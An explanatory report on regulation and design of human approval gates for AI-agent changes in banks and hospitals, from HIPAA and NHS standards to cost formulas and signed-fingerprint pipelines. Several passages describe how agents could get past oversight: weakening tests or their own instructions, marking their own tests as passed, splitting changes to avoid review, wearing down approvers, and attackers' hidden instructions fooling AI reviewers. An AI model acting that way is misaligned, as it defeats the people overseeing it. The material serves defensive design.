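US hospitals and health insurers must follow the HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic patient information. It requires them to assess risks to that information and to re-evaluate their security when "environmental or operational changes" affect it. They must also give each user a unique identity and record activity in systems that hold patient data. If an agent proposes to open a records database to a new supplier, the hospital has to consider the security risk. The rule does not require a named person to approve the change, and it barely addresses changes that endanger patients but not their data.

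The US health department has proposed a much stricter version. It has moved its target for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now classes the work as a long-term action (Davis Wright Tremaine, *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026). Until then, the existing rule still applies (Clark Hill, *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda*, 2026).

England deals with patient safety more directly, through two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards*. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says manufacturers must run a proportionate process for managing clinical risk, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer.

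DCB0160 puts similar duties on a hospital. The hospital's clinical safety officer must be a registered clinician who understands risk management, and must make sure the hospital follows its own process. The hospital keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways the system could harm patients and what staff have done about each one. It also writes a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough to use. Senior management authorises deployment. The hospital must apply the same process when it later modifies the system.

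This gives English hospitals a named clinician to receive an agent's proposals. But the standards leave each hospital to design its own process, and do not require the officer to sign off on every changed setting. A hospital could let its IT team adjust alert thresholds as routine maintenance, and the officer might never see the change. NHS England is reviewing both standards. According to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, the consultation closed on 11 September 2026, and the current versions remain mandatory until replacements take effect.

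### Drug factories

Makers of medicines in the EU follow a guide to good manufacturing practice. Its Annex 11, on computerised systems, dates from 2011 and says that changes, "including system configurations", should follow a defined procedure in a controlled manner. An AI agent must therefore go through the factory's change process to relax the temperature alarm on a vaccine freezer, even if it edits only one number and no code. Annex 11 does not say who should approve the change. A draft revision from July 2025 goes into much more detail on access rights, audit trails and security.

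The new Annex 22 would deal specifically with AI. According to ECA Academy's *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*, the draft provides for change control, performance monitoring and human review where necessary. The draft also stated that generative AI, including large language models, should not be used in critical applications. Most current agents run on large language models, so the draft could stop one from controlling the freezer. It is less clear whether an agent could draft a new alarm limit for an engineer to check and approve.

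The final text may not keep that restriction. Many respondents to the consultation wanted to allow generative AI, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was reconsidering the question at a workshop in June and July 2026. Earlier in the year an EMA official said that the agency had finished reviewing comments on Annex 22, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*, but neither annex was among the documents due for publication soon. Scilife, a software vendor, says the agency aims to send a final text of Annex 22 to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. For now, the 2011 version of Annex 11 applies and Annex 22 is a draft.

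### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Under Article 26, the hospital or other organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

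Article 14's requirement on awareness of automation bias is modest. It sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, and a person can know about the bias and still give in to it. Experiments on clinicians, described in a later section, show how large the problem can be.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved the date on which Article 14 and the other high-risk rules apply to AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. The rules cover devices that need third-party assessment, which leaves out some low-risk ones. The European Parliament had proposed regulating AI devices through medical device law alone. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the final compromise rejected this, so makers will have to comply with both sets of rules. The Commission may still limit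 AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection.

The high-risk rules apply to a device already on the market before August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those made for public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Because a significant redesign can bring an older device under Article 14 for the first time, some makers may put off useful improvements.

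Article 14 of the EU AI Act is about people who oversee an AI system's output, such as a nurse who sees a sepsis alert. It would cover the person approving an agent's change only if the agent were high-risk, which a general IT agent probably isn't. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's amendments, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and a system intended solely for "performance optimisation" has none. A supplier might describe an agent that tunes hospital alerts as reducing risks or as optimising performance.

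### An agent proposes a lower sepsis threshold

In the earlier sepsis example, an agent proposed raising an alert threshold because nurses were dismissing too many warnings. Suppose that at another hospital, the software scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 and alerts staff at 60. An agent finds that several patients developed sepsis without ever reaching 60, so it proposes lowering the threshold to 50.

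The agent supports its proposal with last month's records. Of 1,000 patients, 50 developed sepsis. A threshold of 60 caught 35 of them and produced 100 false alarms. A threshold of 50 would have caught 42 and produced 300 false alarms. The change would catch seven more patients but add 200 false alarms, or about 29 for each extra patient. The share of correct alerts would fall from about one in four to one in eight.

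No calculation can settle whether this change is worthwhile, so whoever approves it needs to know how the wards work. Because sepsis kills quickly, finding one more case may justify 29 false alarms. But nurses who see seven wrong alerts for every right one may start to ignore them all, and the hospital could then treat fewer patients in time.

She also needs better evidence than the agent has given her. One month is a small sample, and in another month the lower threshold might find 3 extra patients or 12. The agent chose 50 after looking at these records, so the hospital should test that threshold on records from a different period. It should also check whether the alerts would have appeared before doctors started antibiotics, because later alerts wouldn't help. Past records can't show how nurses will react to more alerts, so the hospital could try the new threshold on one ward and measure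 how quickly staff respond.

The rule that applies depends on who makes the change. If the manufacturer lowers the sepsis threshold in its device, it must review, test and approve the change under its quality system. In the US, it must also have a plan that covers the change or, if the change could significantly affect safety, make a new submission. In a similar FDA example, a manufacturer retrains patient-monitoring software to produce fewer false alarms. It sets in advance how far sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software detects, may fall below that of the original device. For a lower sepsis threshold, the same approach would limit extra false alarms instead.

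If the hospital makes the change, the requirements vary by country, as the table shows. The table applies when the software is a medical device and its maker lets hospitals choose the threshold.

| Who lowers the threshold | Who must approve | Evidence required | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturer, within an authorised plan | The manufacturer, under its quality system; the FDA has approved the plan | Results that meet the plan's pass marks | Predetermined change control plan; ISO 13485, clause 7.3.9 |
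| US manufacturer, outside a plan | The manufacturer, and the FDA if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Test results and, where needed, a new submission | FDA rules on device changes; ISO 13485, clause 7.3.9 |
| Hospital in England | Whoever the hospital's process names; a clinical safety officer ensures that staff follow the process | Updated hazard log and safety case | DCB0160 |
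| Hospital in the US | No approver named for this setting | None specific to clinical safety | HIPAA applies only if the change affects the security of patient data |
| Hospital in the EU, from August 2028 | No approver named for this setting; trained staff must oversee the software in use | The maker's instructions for use | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |

### When the hospital makes the change

The table shows a gap in US rules. A manufacturer that lowers the threshold for every customer needs test data, a documented approval and perhaps the FDA's agreement. But if a hospital's agent makes the same change locally, no federal rule described here requires a clinician to look at it, although the effect on that hospital's patients is the same. The law relies on the manufacturer to test the range of settings it offers and on a competent person at the hospital to choose among them, but an agent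 may make that choice instead.

The FDA allows a plan to cover changes that differ between hospitals. In its ventilator example, a maker retrains its software for particular sites. But the maker carries out those changes, using methods the FDA has reviewed, and a hospital's own agent has no such plan to follow.

Other US rules close a small part of the gap. Some hospitals let a sepsis alert trigger a standing order, so a nurse can draw blood for tests without first asking a doctor. Medicare's conditions for hospitals require the medical staff and the leaders of nursing and pharmacy to approve standing orders, but the conditions do not clearly require a new approval when someone changes the score that triggers one. Hospitals may also be sued if a careless change harms a patient, which gives them a reason to be careful but no specific procedure to follow.

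The gap is wider when a hospital has written the alert itself. Many records systems let hospitals create rules such as "warn the nurse if temperature and heart rate are both high". US law excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions from its definition of a medical device. If the rule is excluded, neither the hospital nor a manufacturer has any obligation to the FDA when the hospital's agent rewrites it.

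In the EU, a hospital that modifies a device beyond the settings its manufacturer offers may take on the manufacturer's legal duties. The Medical Device Regulation imposes these duties on anyone who modifies a device in a way that could affect its compliance, and the AI Act will do the same for substantial modifications to high-risk systems. This deters hospitals from letting agents rewrite a device's code. It does little to deter them from letting agents change thresholds, because moving a threshold within the permitted range is ordinary use.

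A US hospital can fill the gap with its own policy. It could appoint a clinical safety officer with the same role as England's, and follow the FDA's practice of setting pass marks before testing. It should also compare each proposed threshold with both the original and the current one. Otherwise an agent could lower the alert threshold from 60 to 57, then 54, then 51, with each step small enough to look harmless.

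Even then, a change by the hospital can interact badly with one by the manufacturer. Suppose the hospital has lowered the threshold from the default of 60 to 50, and the manufacturer later retrains its model under an authorised plan. The new model is more accurate at 60 but gives most patients slightly lower scores, so at 50 it misses some patients the old version would have caught. Neither party has a new change to approve, because the manufacturer has followed its plan and the hospital has changed nothing since. The hospital would need to retest its threshold, but it can do so only if it notices the update. Of the authorised plans that described how the manufacturer would notify users, 70% relied at least partly on changes to labelling or instructions, according to Eglovitch, and only 30% included writing to customers directly.

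## Deciding which changes need a person's approval

Most financial and healthcare rules let firms decide which changes a person must review one by one. A bank that makes nearly 14,000 changes a day has to be selective, because engineers asked to review them all will approve changes they haven't read. But if they review too few, an agent could weaken a fraud control without anyone noticing. Even where the law requires approval for every change, as EU DORA does, a firm has a good case for approving routine types in advance, much as the FDA does for some changes to medical devices.

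One workable method is to ask five questions about each change and use the answers to assign it one of four approval levels. Neither EU DORA nor the FDA prescribes this scheme, and a firm could reasonably set different boundaries between the levels.

### Five questions about a change

The most important question is whether the change alters a control, such as an approval rule, access right, log, test, alarm or limit on what agents may do. A test may catch a fault in an agent's payment fix, but if the agent has also weakened the test, the fault may go unnoticed until customers complain. Changes to controls are easy to overlook because they can be tiny. For example, adding two zeros raises an alarm's trigger from 100 failed logins an hour to 10,000. An agent's own instructions are also a control, since an agent that can rewrite them can remove its own limits.

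A change that loosens a control deserves more scrutiny than one that tightens it. Tightening can still do harm, for example when a stricter fraud rule blocks people's wages. If nobody is sure whether a change loosens or tightens a control, the firm should treat it as loosening.

The firm should also ask how the worst plausible mistake in the change could affect money or patient safety, whatever the change is meant to do. Even an administrative change, such as rewording a hospital's appointment reminders, could lead a patient to eat before an operation if the new wording left out the instruction to fast.

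Whether a change is reversible depends on all of its effects. A bank can replace a faulty fraud rule with the old one in minutes, but it may never recover the money that thieves moved while the faulty rule was running. Changes to a database's structure are often harder to undo than changes to a program, because new records keep arriving in the new form. It is safest to count a change as reversible only if staff have practised the rollback and would notice a fault in time to use it.

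To judge how far the damage from a faulty change could spread, the firm needs to know what else relies on the part being changed. Ten new lines of code in a login service that 40 systems share can do more damage than a complete rewrite of one department's reports. A staged release helps only if staff can detect the fault from the measurements while the release is still small.

Novelty depends on whether the firm has made this type of change often enough to know how it can go wrong. The agent's experience also counts, because engineers may have resized a database hundreds of times when the agent has never done it. When the supplier replaces the model behind an agent, the firm should treat even familiar work as partly new.

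The strictest answer should decide the level. If a firm adds up points instead, low scores on some questions can offset a serious problem on another. Suppose a firm scores each question from 0 to 4 and requires a person's approval at 10 points or more. An agent proposes to delete an old archive of access logs. The deletion is irreversible and destroys evidence, so it scores 4 on reversibility and 4 on controls. It scores 0 on the other questions because it affects no money or patients, touches only one archive and is a familiar task. The total is 8, so the deletion goes ahead without anyone reviewing it.

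A program can answer some of the questions from facts such as which files the change touches and how many systems use them. The agent that wrote the change may ask for a stricter approval level but should never be able to choose a looser one. If neither the program nor a person has classified a change, the change should wait for an approver.

### From advance approval to two signatures

Changes at the lowest level are familiar, small and easy to undo. They are pre-approved, so an agent may make them within set limits, and staff check a sample afterwards. Watched changes are also of a type that people have approved in advance, but they reach more users. The agent releases them in stages while a person on duty monitors the measurements and can stop the release.

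Single approval requires one independent person to accept the change before it takes effect. It suits changes that could affect money or patients, are hard to undo, or are new to the firm or the agent. Dual approval requires two people and suits changes that loosen a control or could do severe and lasting harm.

| Level | What happens before the change takes effect | Finance example | Healthcare example |
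|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved | A program confirms that the change is within its limits | Adding up to 20% more server capacity to a busy service | Adding storage to an X-ray archive, up to a set amount |
| Watched | A program confirms the type, and a person on duty is ready to stop the release | Updating the map software in a banking app's branch finder | Updating the software behind a hospital's visitor information screens |
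| Single approval | One independent person with the right knowledge accepts it | A fix to stop duplicate payments | A trial of a lower sepsis alert threshold on one ward |
| Dual approval | Two people from different functions accept it | Giving an agent direct access to the payment system | Raising a dose limit in the drug library for every infusion pump |

Dual approval adds little if both approvers are engineers who read the same summary. For the infusion pumps, a pharmacist could check the dose while a clinical safety officer checks which wards will receive the new library and what happens to pumps in use at the time.

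Even a small settings change can need the highest level of approval. Suppose an insurer pays claims below £500 automatically and sends the rest to staff. Its AI agent finds that staff approve nearly every claim between £500 and £750, and proposes raising the limit to £750. The insurer could reverse this change in seconds by editing one number in a settings file. But staff would review fewer claims, and the insurer would struggle to recover money from fraudsters who discovered the new limit. Because the change loosens a control, both the claims department and the fraud team should approve it.

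If the agent proposed lowering the limit to £400, more claims would reach staff and customers would wait longer for their money. One approver from the claims department could decide whether the change was worthwhile.

### Limits approved in advance

Pre-approved limits determine how many changes people have to review, so they need as much care as any single approval. A usable limit might allow an agent to add capacity to 12 named services, up to 20% above their level on 1 March and no more than twice a day, until 30 June.

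The fixed date prevents increases from compounding. If the agent could add 20% to whatever capacity it found, four increases in a row would more than double the original amount. The cap of two changes a day gives staff time to notice a problem. The expiry date requires the limit's owner to review it, since the service, the agent or the model behind it may have changed by then.

Limits on an agent's actions may not be enough. In *Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper from Dubai's financial regulator (DFSA), one test of a firm's resilience is whether it controls intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. Suppose attackers flood a bank's website with false requests, and the agent adds 20% more capacity, which is within its limit. The bank is now paying to serve the attackers. The bank could also set a condition on the outcome, such as requiring the agent to stop and ask a person if traffic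 has risen but customer logins have not.

A limit is also weak if it exists only in the agent's instructions. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. An agent without permission to delete files can still be manipulated into trying, but the attempt will fail.

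A cautious firm can start an agent at single approval and move some types of change to lighter oversight once the agent has a good record. It should decide in advance what would make it reverse that move. In its June 2026 consultation, the Financial Stability Board suggested setting triggers for switching from one form of oversight to another, based on performance measures or users' requests. For example, a bank might return server changes to single approval after any failed rollback. The board also advised firms to watch which tools and data an agent uses, because an agent that starts to query unrelated databases may be going beyond its task.

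### When a gate pays for itself

The five questions sort changes by risk, but a firm also needs to know whether a particular gate is worth its cost. A simple test compares the average loss that the gate prevents with the cost of operating it. The gate pays when:

**p × d × L > c + T × h**

Here p is the chance, after any automated tests, that the change is harmful. The catch rate, d, is the share of harmful changes that reviewers stop, and L is the loss the firm avoids when they stop one. The review costs c, the change waits T hours, and each hour of waiting costs h.

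Suppose a bank's agent rewrites the code that calculates account fees. A harmful fault would overcharge 10,000 customers, and refunding them and putting things right would cost an average of £20 per customer, so the loss, L, would be £200,000. The chance of such a fault is 0.5%, and reviewers catch 60% of them. Requiring approval therefore prevents an average loss of 0.005 × 0.6 × £200,000 = £600 per change. The review costs £75 and delays the change by four hours, which costs another £50 an hour, for a total of £275. The bank saves an average of £325 per change by requiring approval.

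Suppose instead that the agent is changing an internal staff directory, where a fault would cost only £2,000. With the other figures unchanged, requiring approval prevents an average loss of £6 but still costs £275. At these rates, approval is worthwhile only if a fault would cost more than about £92,000.

An urgent security patch gives a different result. The loss from a faulty patch may again be £200,000, but each hour of waiting leaves the bank open to attack, at an expected cost of £2,000. The benefit of the gate is still £600, but a four-hour wait raises its cost to £75 + 4 × £2,000 = £8,075. Speeding up the review may be better than abolishing it. If an engineer could approve the patch within about 15 minutes, the benefit of the gate would again exceed its cost.

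A staged release can also change whether the gate is worth its cost. If the bank applies the new fee code to 1% of customers and always notices faults at that point, L falls from £200,000 to £2,000 and the gate costs more than it saves. But some faults don't show up in the measurements, as with the payment fix that silently blocked genuine payments. If the staged release stops only half of the faults at 1%, the average L is £101,000. The gate then prevents a loss of £303 and costs £275, so it is barely worth keeping.

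None of these inputs is easy to measure, but errors in some matter more than errors in others. In the fee example, the gate would still be worth its cost if reviewers caught only 28% of harmful changes. A later section covers how often real reviewers catch them. L is usually the least certain figure, because it depends on how long a fault runs before someone notices. A firm that can't tell whether L is closer to £50,000 or £500,000 should do the calculation with both. If the two results disagree on whether the gate is worthwhile, the firm should keep it while collecting better evidence.

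L should also include losses to customers and patients, even those the firm would never have to pay for. A bank that counts only its own refunds will undervalue the review.

A firm can also use the test to work out how much evidence it needs before it drops a gate. For the fee code, a review is no longer worth its cost once the chance of a harmful change is below about 0.23%. If the agent has made 300 similar changes without a harmful one, a standard statistical rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of changes) lets the firm be 95% confident only that the true rate of harmful changes is below 1%. The firm would need about 1,300 harmless changes to show that the rate is below 0.23%. Both figures assume that the changes were alike, that the agent's model stayed the same, and that somebody would have noticed any harm.

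### Costs and duties outside the formula

The average loss from past faults is a poor guide to the risk of a rare catastrophe. In the staff directory example, a typical fault costs £2,000. If one harmful change in 1,000 opened a route into the bank's main systems and cost £100 million, the average loss would rise to about £102,000. The gate would then prevent a loss of £306 per change, which is more than it costs to run. But the bank's own records might not show this risk, because even after 200 harmful changes to the directory, there would be an 82% chance that none had been catastrophic.

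A bank could also fail after one enormous loss, and years of small savings on reviews wouldn't make up for that. In a hospital the loss may be a death, and many people would refuse to weigh a patient's life against an engineer's time. The hospital can first set a safety requirement, such as a pharmacist's approval for every increase in a dose limit, and then use the formula to compare ways of meeting it.

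Legal duties apply whatever the result of the formula. At an EU investment firm, the designated person must authorise a substantial update to a trading algorithm even if the expected benefit is only £6. The formula can still help the firm decide how much to spend on checks beyond the legal minimum.

The formula also assesses each change separately. Suppose an agent files 100 small changes to a bank's fraud rules, each with a potential loss of £2,000. Reviewing each one separately would prevent a loss of £6 and cost £275, so the bank would review none of them. Reviewing all 100 together could prevent a loss of £600, which would justify the cost if the batch took about as long to review as a single change normally does. The batch review could also reveal a pattern that no single change shows, such as the agent relaxing every rule that applies to new payees.

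Grouping related changes also makes it harder for an agent, or an engineer in a hurry, to avoid approval by splitting a large change into small ones. A firm can limit the total changes to each system in a given period, beyond which even a trivial change needs a person's approval.

### The Financial Stability Board's forms of oversight

The Financial Stability Board's June consultation described six common forms of human oversight under its Sound Practice 10. Most of its examples are decisions about customers, such as claims and loans, but each form is also useful for managing system changes.

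| Form of oversight | What people do | Use for changes |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision the AI makes | Single and dual approval |
| AI in the loop | Use AI to support their monitoring, for example by responding to its alerts | Following many releases at once |
| Human on the loop | Intervene from time to time or when necessary, for example when the AI's confidence is low | Watched changes |
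| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | Pre-approved changes |
| Kill switch | Halt the AI or reduce its autonomy | Stopping an agent at any level |
| Contestability | Hear appeals from people the AI's output affects | Finding harm that tests and reviewers missed |

The forms are easy to combine, and some are of little use alone. A kill switch stops an agent from making more changes but does not undo those it has already made. Contestability helps only people who realise that something has gone wrong.

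The consultation described human in command as "aimed at" highly autonomous AI, such as agents, but that description is not a recommendation to drop individual approvals. It also suggested that firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval, including high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original scope. An agent can therefore work under human in command most of the time and under human in the loop for its riskiest changes.

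The board was stricter about agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money. Its suggestions included human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, restrictions on direct access to payment systems, and a record of each agent's transactions. If an agent needs approval to send more than £10,000, anyone who can raise that limit can remove the protection. Raising the limit should therefore need dual approval, and the agent should not be able to do it at all.

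The final report came out on 15 October 2026. DIGIT reported that it still contains 12 voluntary practices and adds material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the board now calls for more intensive human oversight of agents in higher-risk uses, and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. A sorting scheme with written rules for each level is one way to provide those triggers.

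The board also withdrew its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now advises them to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Firms should therefore judge each type of change separately when deciding whether to give an agent more freedom. If an engineer has handled payment fixes well for a year, a manager can reasonably assume that the engineer will be careful with access rights too, but the same record from an agent is much weaker evidence.

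### Whether people can approve everything agents do

Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has said that it is "unlikely to be realistic" to expect a person to approve everything an AI agent does (quoted in Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). She added that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed. In a speech on 29 June 2026, she argued that AI capabilities appeared to be accelerating and that central banks should prepare for more surprises (Breeden, 2026).

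*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board thought retaining overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop. In February, members of the Bank's AI consortium had already raised doubts about human-in-the-loop oversight.

Breeden's point is strong for the agents she was discussing, which trade or buy things for customers. A person can't approve thousands of trades a second. But changes to the systems behind those trades are less frequent, and each can affect every trade that follows. A bank may be right to let an agent trade without approval but require two people to approve a change to its trading limits.

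Her argument also doesn't conflict directly with the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to keep a human in the loop, because the directorate and its partners want agents kept to low-risk tasks, where there would be less to approve. The disagreement matters in practice when a firm gives agents more work than its staff can review, and can either hold the agents back or stop reviewing some of their changes. The financial officials put more weight on accountability as agents spread, while the cyber security agencies would limit what the agents do. For changes that loosen a control or could injure a patient, holding the agents back is the better choice, because a delay usually does less damage than a harmful change would.

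A third option is to have AI review the changes that people can't. The Financial Stability Board accepted in its consultation that monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous or done by AI, although firms and individuals would remain accountable. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, reported in May that some of its members are experimenting with using AI to assess other AI systems, an approach it calls "AI as a judge".

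The best argument for AI reviewers is their low cost. Suppose an AI review of the staff directory change costs £1, takes three minutes and catches 60% of harmful changes. It would prevent an average loss of £6 for a total cost of £3.50, so it would be worth the money even though a human review would not. Few people would object, since otherwise nobody would read the change.

The harder case is the fee code, where a fault could cost £200,000. If an AI reviewer first removes 60% of the harmful changes, about 0.2% of the changes that reach the engineer are harmful. Even if she catches 60% of those harmful changes, her review prevents an average loss of £240 per change and costs £275. On these figures, the bank should let the AI reviewer replace her.

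That conclusion depends on the AI reviewer performing as well on the agent's real faults as it did in tests, which is doubtful if the two systems make similar mistakes. Of 100 harmful changes, the AI reviewer stops 60 and misses 40. If the engineer's blind spots are unrelated to the reviewer's, she stops 24 of those 40 and leaves 16. A second copy of the AI reviewer could miss the same 40. If the agent that wrote the changes shares the reviewer's blind spots, its faults will tend to be ones the reviewer misses, and the reviewer may stop fewer than 60 in the first place.

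Human reviewers also share blind spots, especially when they have the same training or rely on the same summary, but firms can at least choose an approver from another profession. Even AI models from different suppliers may have learned from much of the same material, so a firm should test two models on the same faults and count how many both miss.

Deliberate attacks are a further problem, because the attacker can keep looking for something that works. A hidden instruction that fools an AI reviewer once will probably fool it again, however well the reviewer catches honest mistakes on average. In a response to the consultation, Chipo P pointed to a breach in June 2026 in which Meta's AI customer support agent did what attackers asked, so they did not need to hack it. The consultation did suggest restricting agents' access to other systems and to payments, so Chipo P overstated the omission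 in criticising the board for ignoring the boundary between an agent and the live systems it can act on. An AI reviewer is a poor substitute for such restrictions, because an attacker who can persuade the agent may also persuade the reviewer.

An AI reviewer is therefore most useful as the only reader of pre-approved and watched changes, and as an adviser to the people who decide on the rest. Because the reviewer is itself a control, an engineer should need dual approval to change its model, instructions or passing score, even by a single word.

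## Building the gate so that only approved changes run

An approval gate works only if changes can't reach the live system any other way. If a bank tells its agent to ask before altering the payment database but also gives it the database password, only the agent's instructions prevent it from making unapproved changes. The bank has to take the password away and let the agent change the database only through a system that holds each change until someone approves it.

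### The agent's identity and access rights

Staff often lend agents their own logins because that is the quickest way to get the agents working. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends instead giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

Shared logins are especially dangerous at an approval gate. An agent running on an engineer's laptop under her account could open the approval page and click "accept" as her. Approvers should therefore confirm each decision with something the agent can't operate, such as a physical security key that they have to touch.

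The agent needs permission to read code and logs, work on a copy of the system and submit requests, but no standing permission to change the live system. Its credentials should expire when the task ends, so that stolen ones soon become useless. The bank also has to search for forgotten passwords, because NIST warns that agents may use stray credentials to gain more access. For example, an agent that can read a log can use an administrator's password left in it.

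Only the release pipeline, the software that installs a change once it has met every condition, has permission to alter the live system. Microsoft's *Building an operations assistant on Azure that waits for approval* (2026) gives a small working example. When the assistant tries to open an incident report, it only creates a pending record. After a person confirms, a separate part of the program carries out the action as stored in that record, not any version that the browser sends back.

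Some hospital systems have no such pipeline, because administrators change settings by hand on a screen. The hospital can still keep the administrator's login from the agent and have a named staff member enter the approved values. A colleague can then compare an export of the live settings with the approved file.

Anyone who controls the pipeline can bypass the gate, and the pipeline's default settings may also leave gaps. GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code, lets an organisation require approvals and passed tests before new code joins the main version. But GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that administrators are exempt by default. A skipped test also satisfies the requirement, and any person or program with write access can mark a test as passed unless the organisation accepts results only from a named source. An agent with write access could therefore mark the tests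 on its own changes as passed. A bank should close all three gaps and require dual approval for any change to the pipeline's settings.

Official standards written for agents are not ready. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to tie an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* now offers a summary of the replies but no practice guide. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* also describes a planned set of security controls for agents, but as of 20 October it listed none as published. Meanwhile, firms can use general standards such as SPIFFE, which gives programs identities that other programs can verify, and OAuth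 2.0, which grants limited access without sharing a password.

### Tying the approval to the exact change

A request should contain the exact change, the test results, the affected systems, a rollback plan and the expected effect. When it arrives, the pipeline stores the change and calculates its cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard formula derives from a file. Altering even one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. The approver signs the fingerprint, and the pipeline recalculates it just before release. If the new fingerprint doesn't match the signed one, the change does not run.

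Suppose an analyst approves a fraud rule that holds any transfer above £5,000 to a new payee. An hour later, the agent corrects the rule's description and accidentally changes the limit to £500. If the approval is tied only to "request 4127", the pipeline installs the new version and the bank holds thousands of ordinary payments. Tying the approval to the rule's fingerprint prevents this, because the edit then cancels the approval.

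Attackers can use the same gap. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* describes an attacker who waits for the approval and adds dangerous code just before release. EU payments law deals with a similar risk for customers. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, the code that authorises a payment is specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either makes it invalid.

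The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects the result, including settings, the target system, the rollback script and outside components, which are easy to forget. If the approved code has the pipeline fetch "the latest version" of a software library, the supplier can change what runs without changing the fingerprint. The request should name an exact version and include that version's fingerprint.

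Even a change that runs exactly as approved can cause harm if the system around it has changed. *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets*, from Amazon Web Services, gives an example. A team has set a program's memory to 128 MB, and an engineer raises it by hand to 512 MB during an outage. A colleague who doesn't know this later requests 256 MB to double the memory. An approver who sees only the old and new files would also expect it to double, but the release would halve the memory and might bring the outage back.

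A similar problem can occur in healthcare. On Monday, an AI agent builds a new drug library for a hospital's infusion pumps from a copy of the live one, and a pharmacist approves it. On Tuesday, a colleague corrects a dangerous dose limit in the live library. On Wednesday, the hospital releases the approved library, which overwrites the correction.

The pipeline should therefore record the state of the system when the approver sees the request, and check it again before release. If the relevant parts differ, the request goes back to her. When ten teams edit the same code, approvals may lapse several times a day, and reviewers may start to renew them without reading the requests. It helps to recheck only the parts the proposed change depends on, and to show the approver what has changed since she last looked.

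Approvals should also expire, because no automatic check covers every circumstance. An approver who accepts a stricter fraud rule on an ordinary Tuesday may not want it to start on the busiest shopping day of the year. Expiry after one day is reasonable for many changes. Each approval should work only once. Otherwise an agent could use a single approval to add 20% more server capacity several times, or reinstall a faulty fix after the engineer on duty had rolled it back.

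### Choosing approvers and handling silence

The pipeline needs a list of who may approve changes to each system. GitHub lets organisations name "code owners" for this purpose. The list should reflect knowledge as well as rank, so a hospital might name a pharmacist for dose limits and a database engineer for the software that stores them.

Conflicts of interest are harder to catch when an agent submits the work. GitHub can require approval from someone other than the person who submitted the latest version. But if the agent submits under its own identity, the engineer who gave it the task can still approve the change. The request therefore has to record who set the task, and the pipeline has to reject that person's approval. Microsoft's example instead allows only the person who asked for the incident report to confirm it. That is reasonable for a report in her own name, but Microsoft notes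 that riskier actions may need a second person.

A NIST control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* calls for approval by two people who have the skill to judge whether the change is correct and are accountable for it. It suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Both people should sign the same fingerprint. Hiding the first person's decision until the second has decided is also sensible, so that the second doesn't simply defer to the first.

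If nobody responds to an approval request, the change should not go ahead. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit, then escalation to a second reviewer or to management, and finally a safe default, which usually means blocking the change. A bank might allow the named engineer two hours and her deputy another two before the request lapses. A manager who doesn't understand the change is a poor last resort because he can't properly review it. Staff need a separate emergency route for cases where leaving the system alone would be dangerous.

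An agent can also wear approvers down with repeated requests. NIST compares frequent approval prompts to an attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one. Asking once about a complete change is better than asking at every step. The pipeline should also limit how often an agent can resubmit a rejected change, show the earlier rejections, and send the new version to the same approver. Otherwise the agent could keep trying until it reached someone more lenient.

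### What the approver should see

The approver's screen should begin with a short list of actual differences and predicted effects. Tools that the agent can't influence should produce both. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a design in which a gateway outside the agent's control builds the approval screen from the stored action and later runs only that action.

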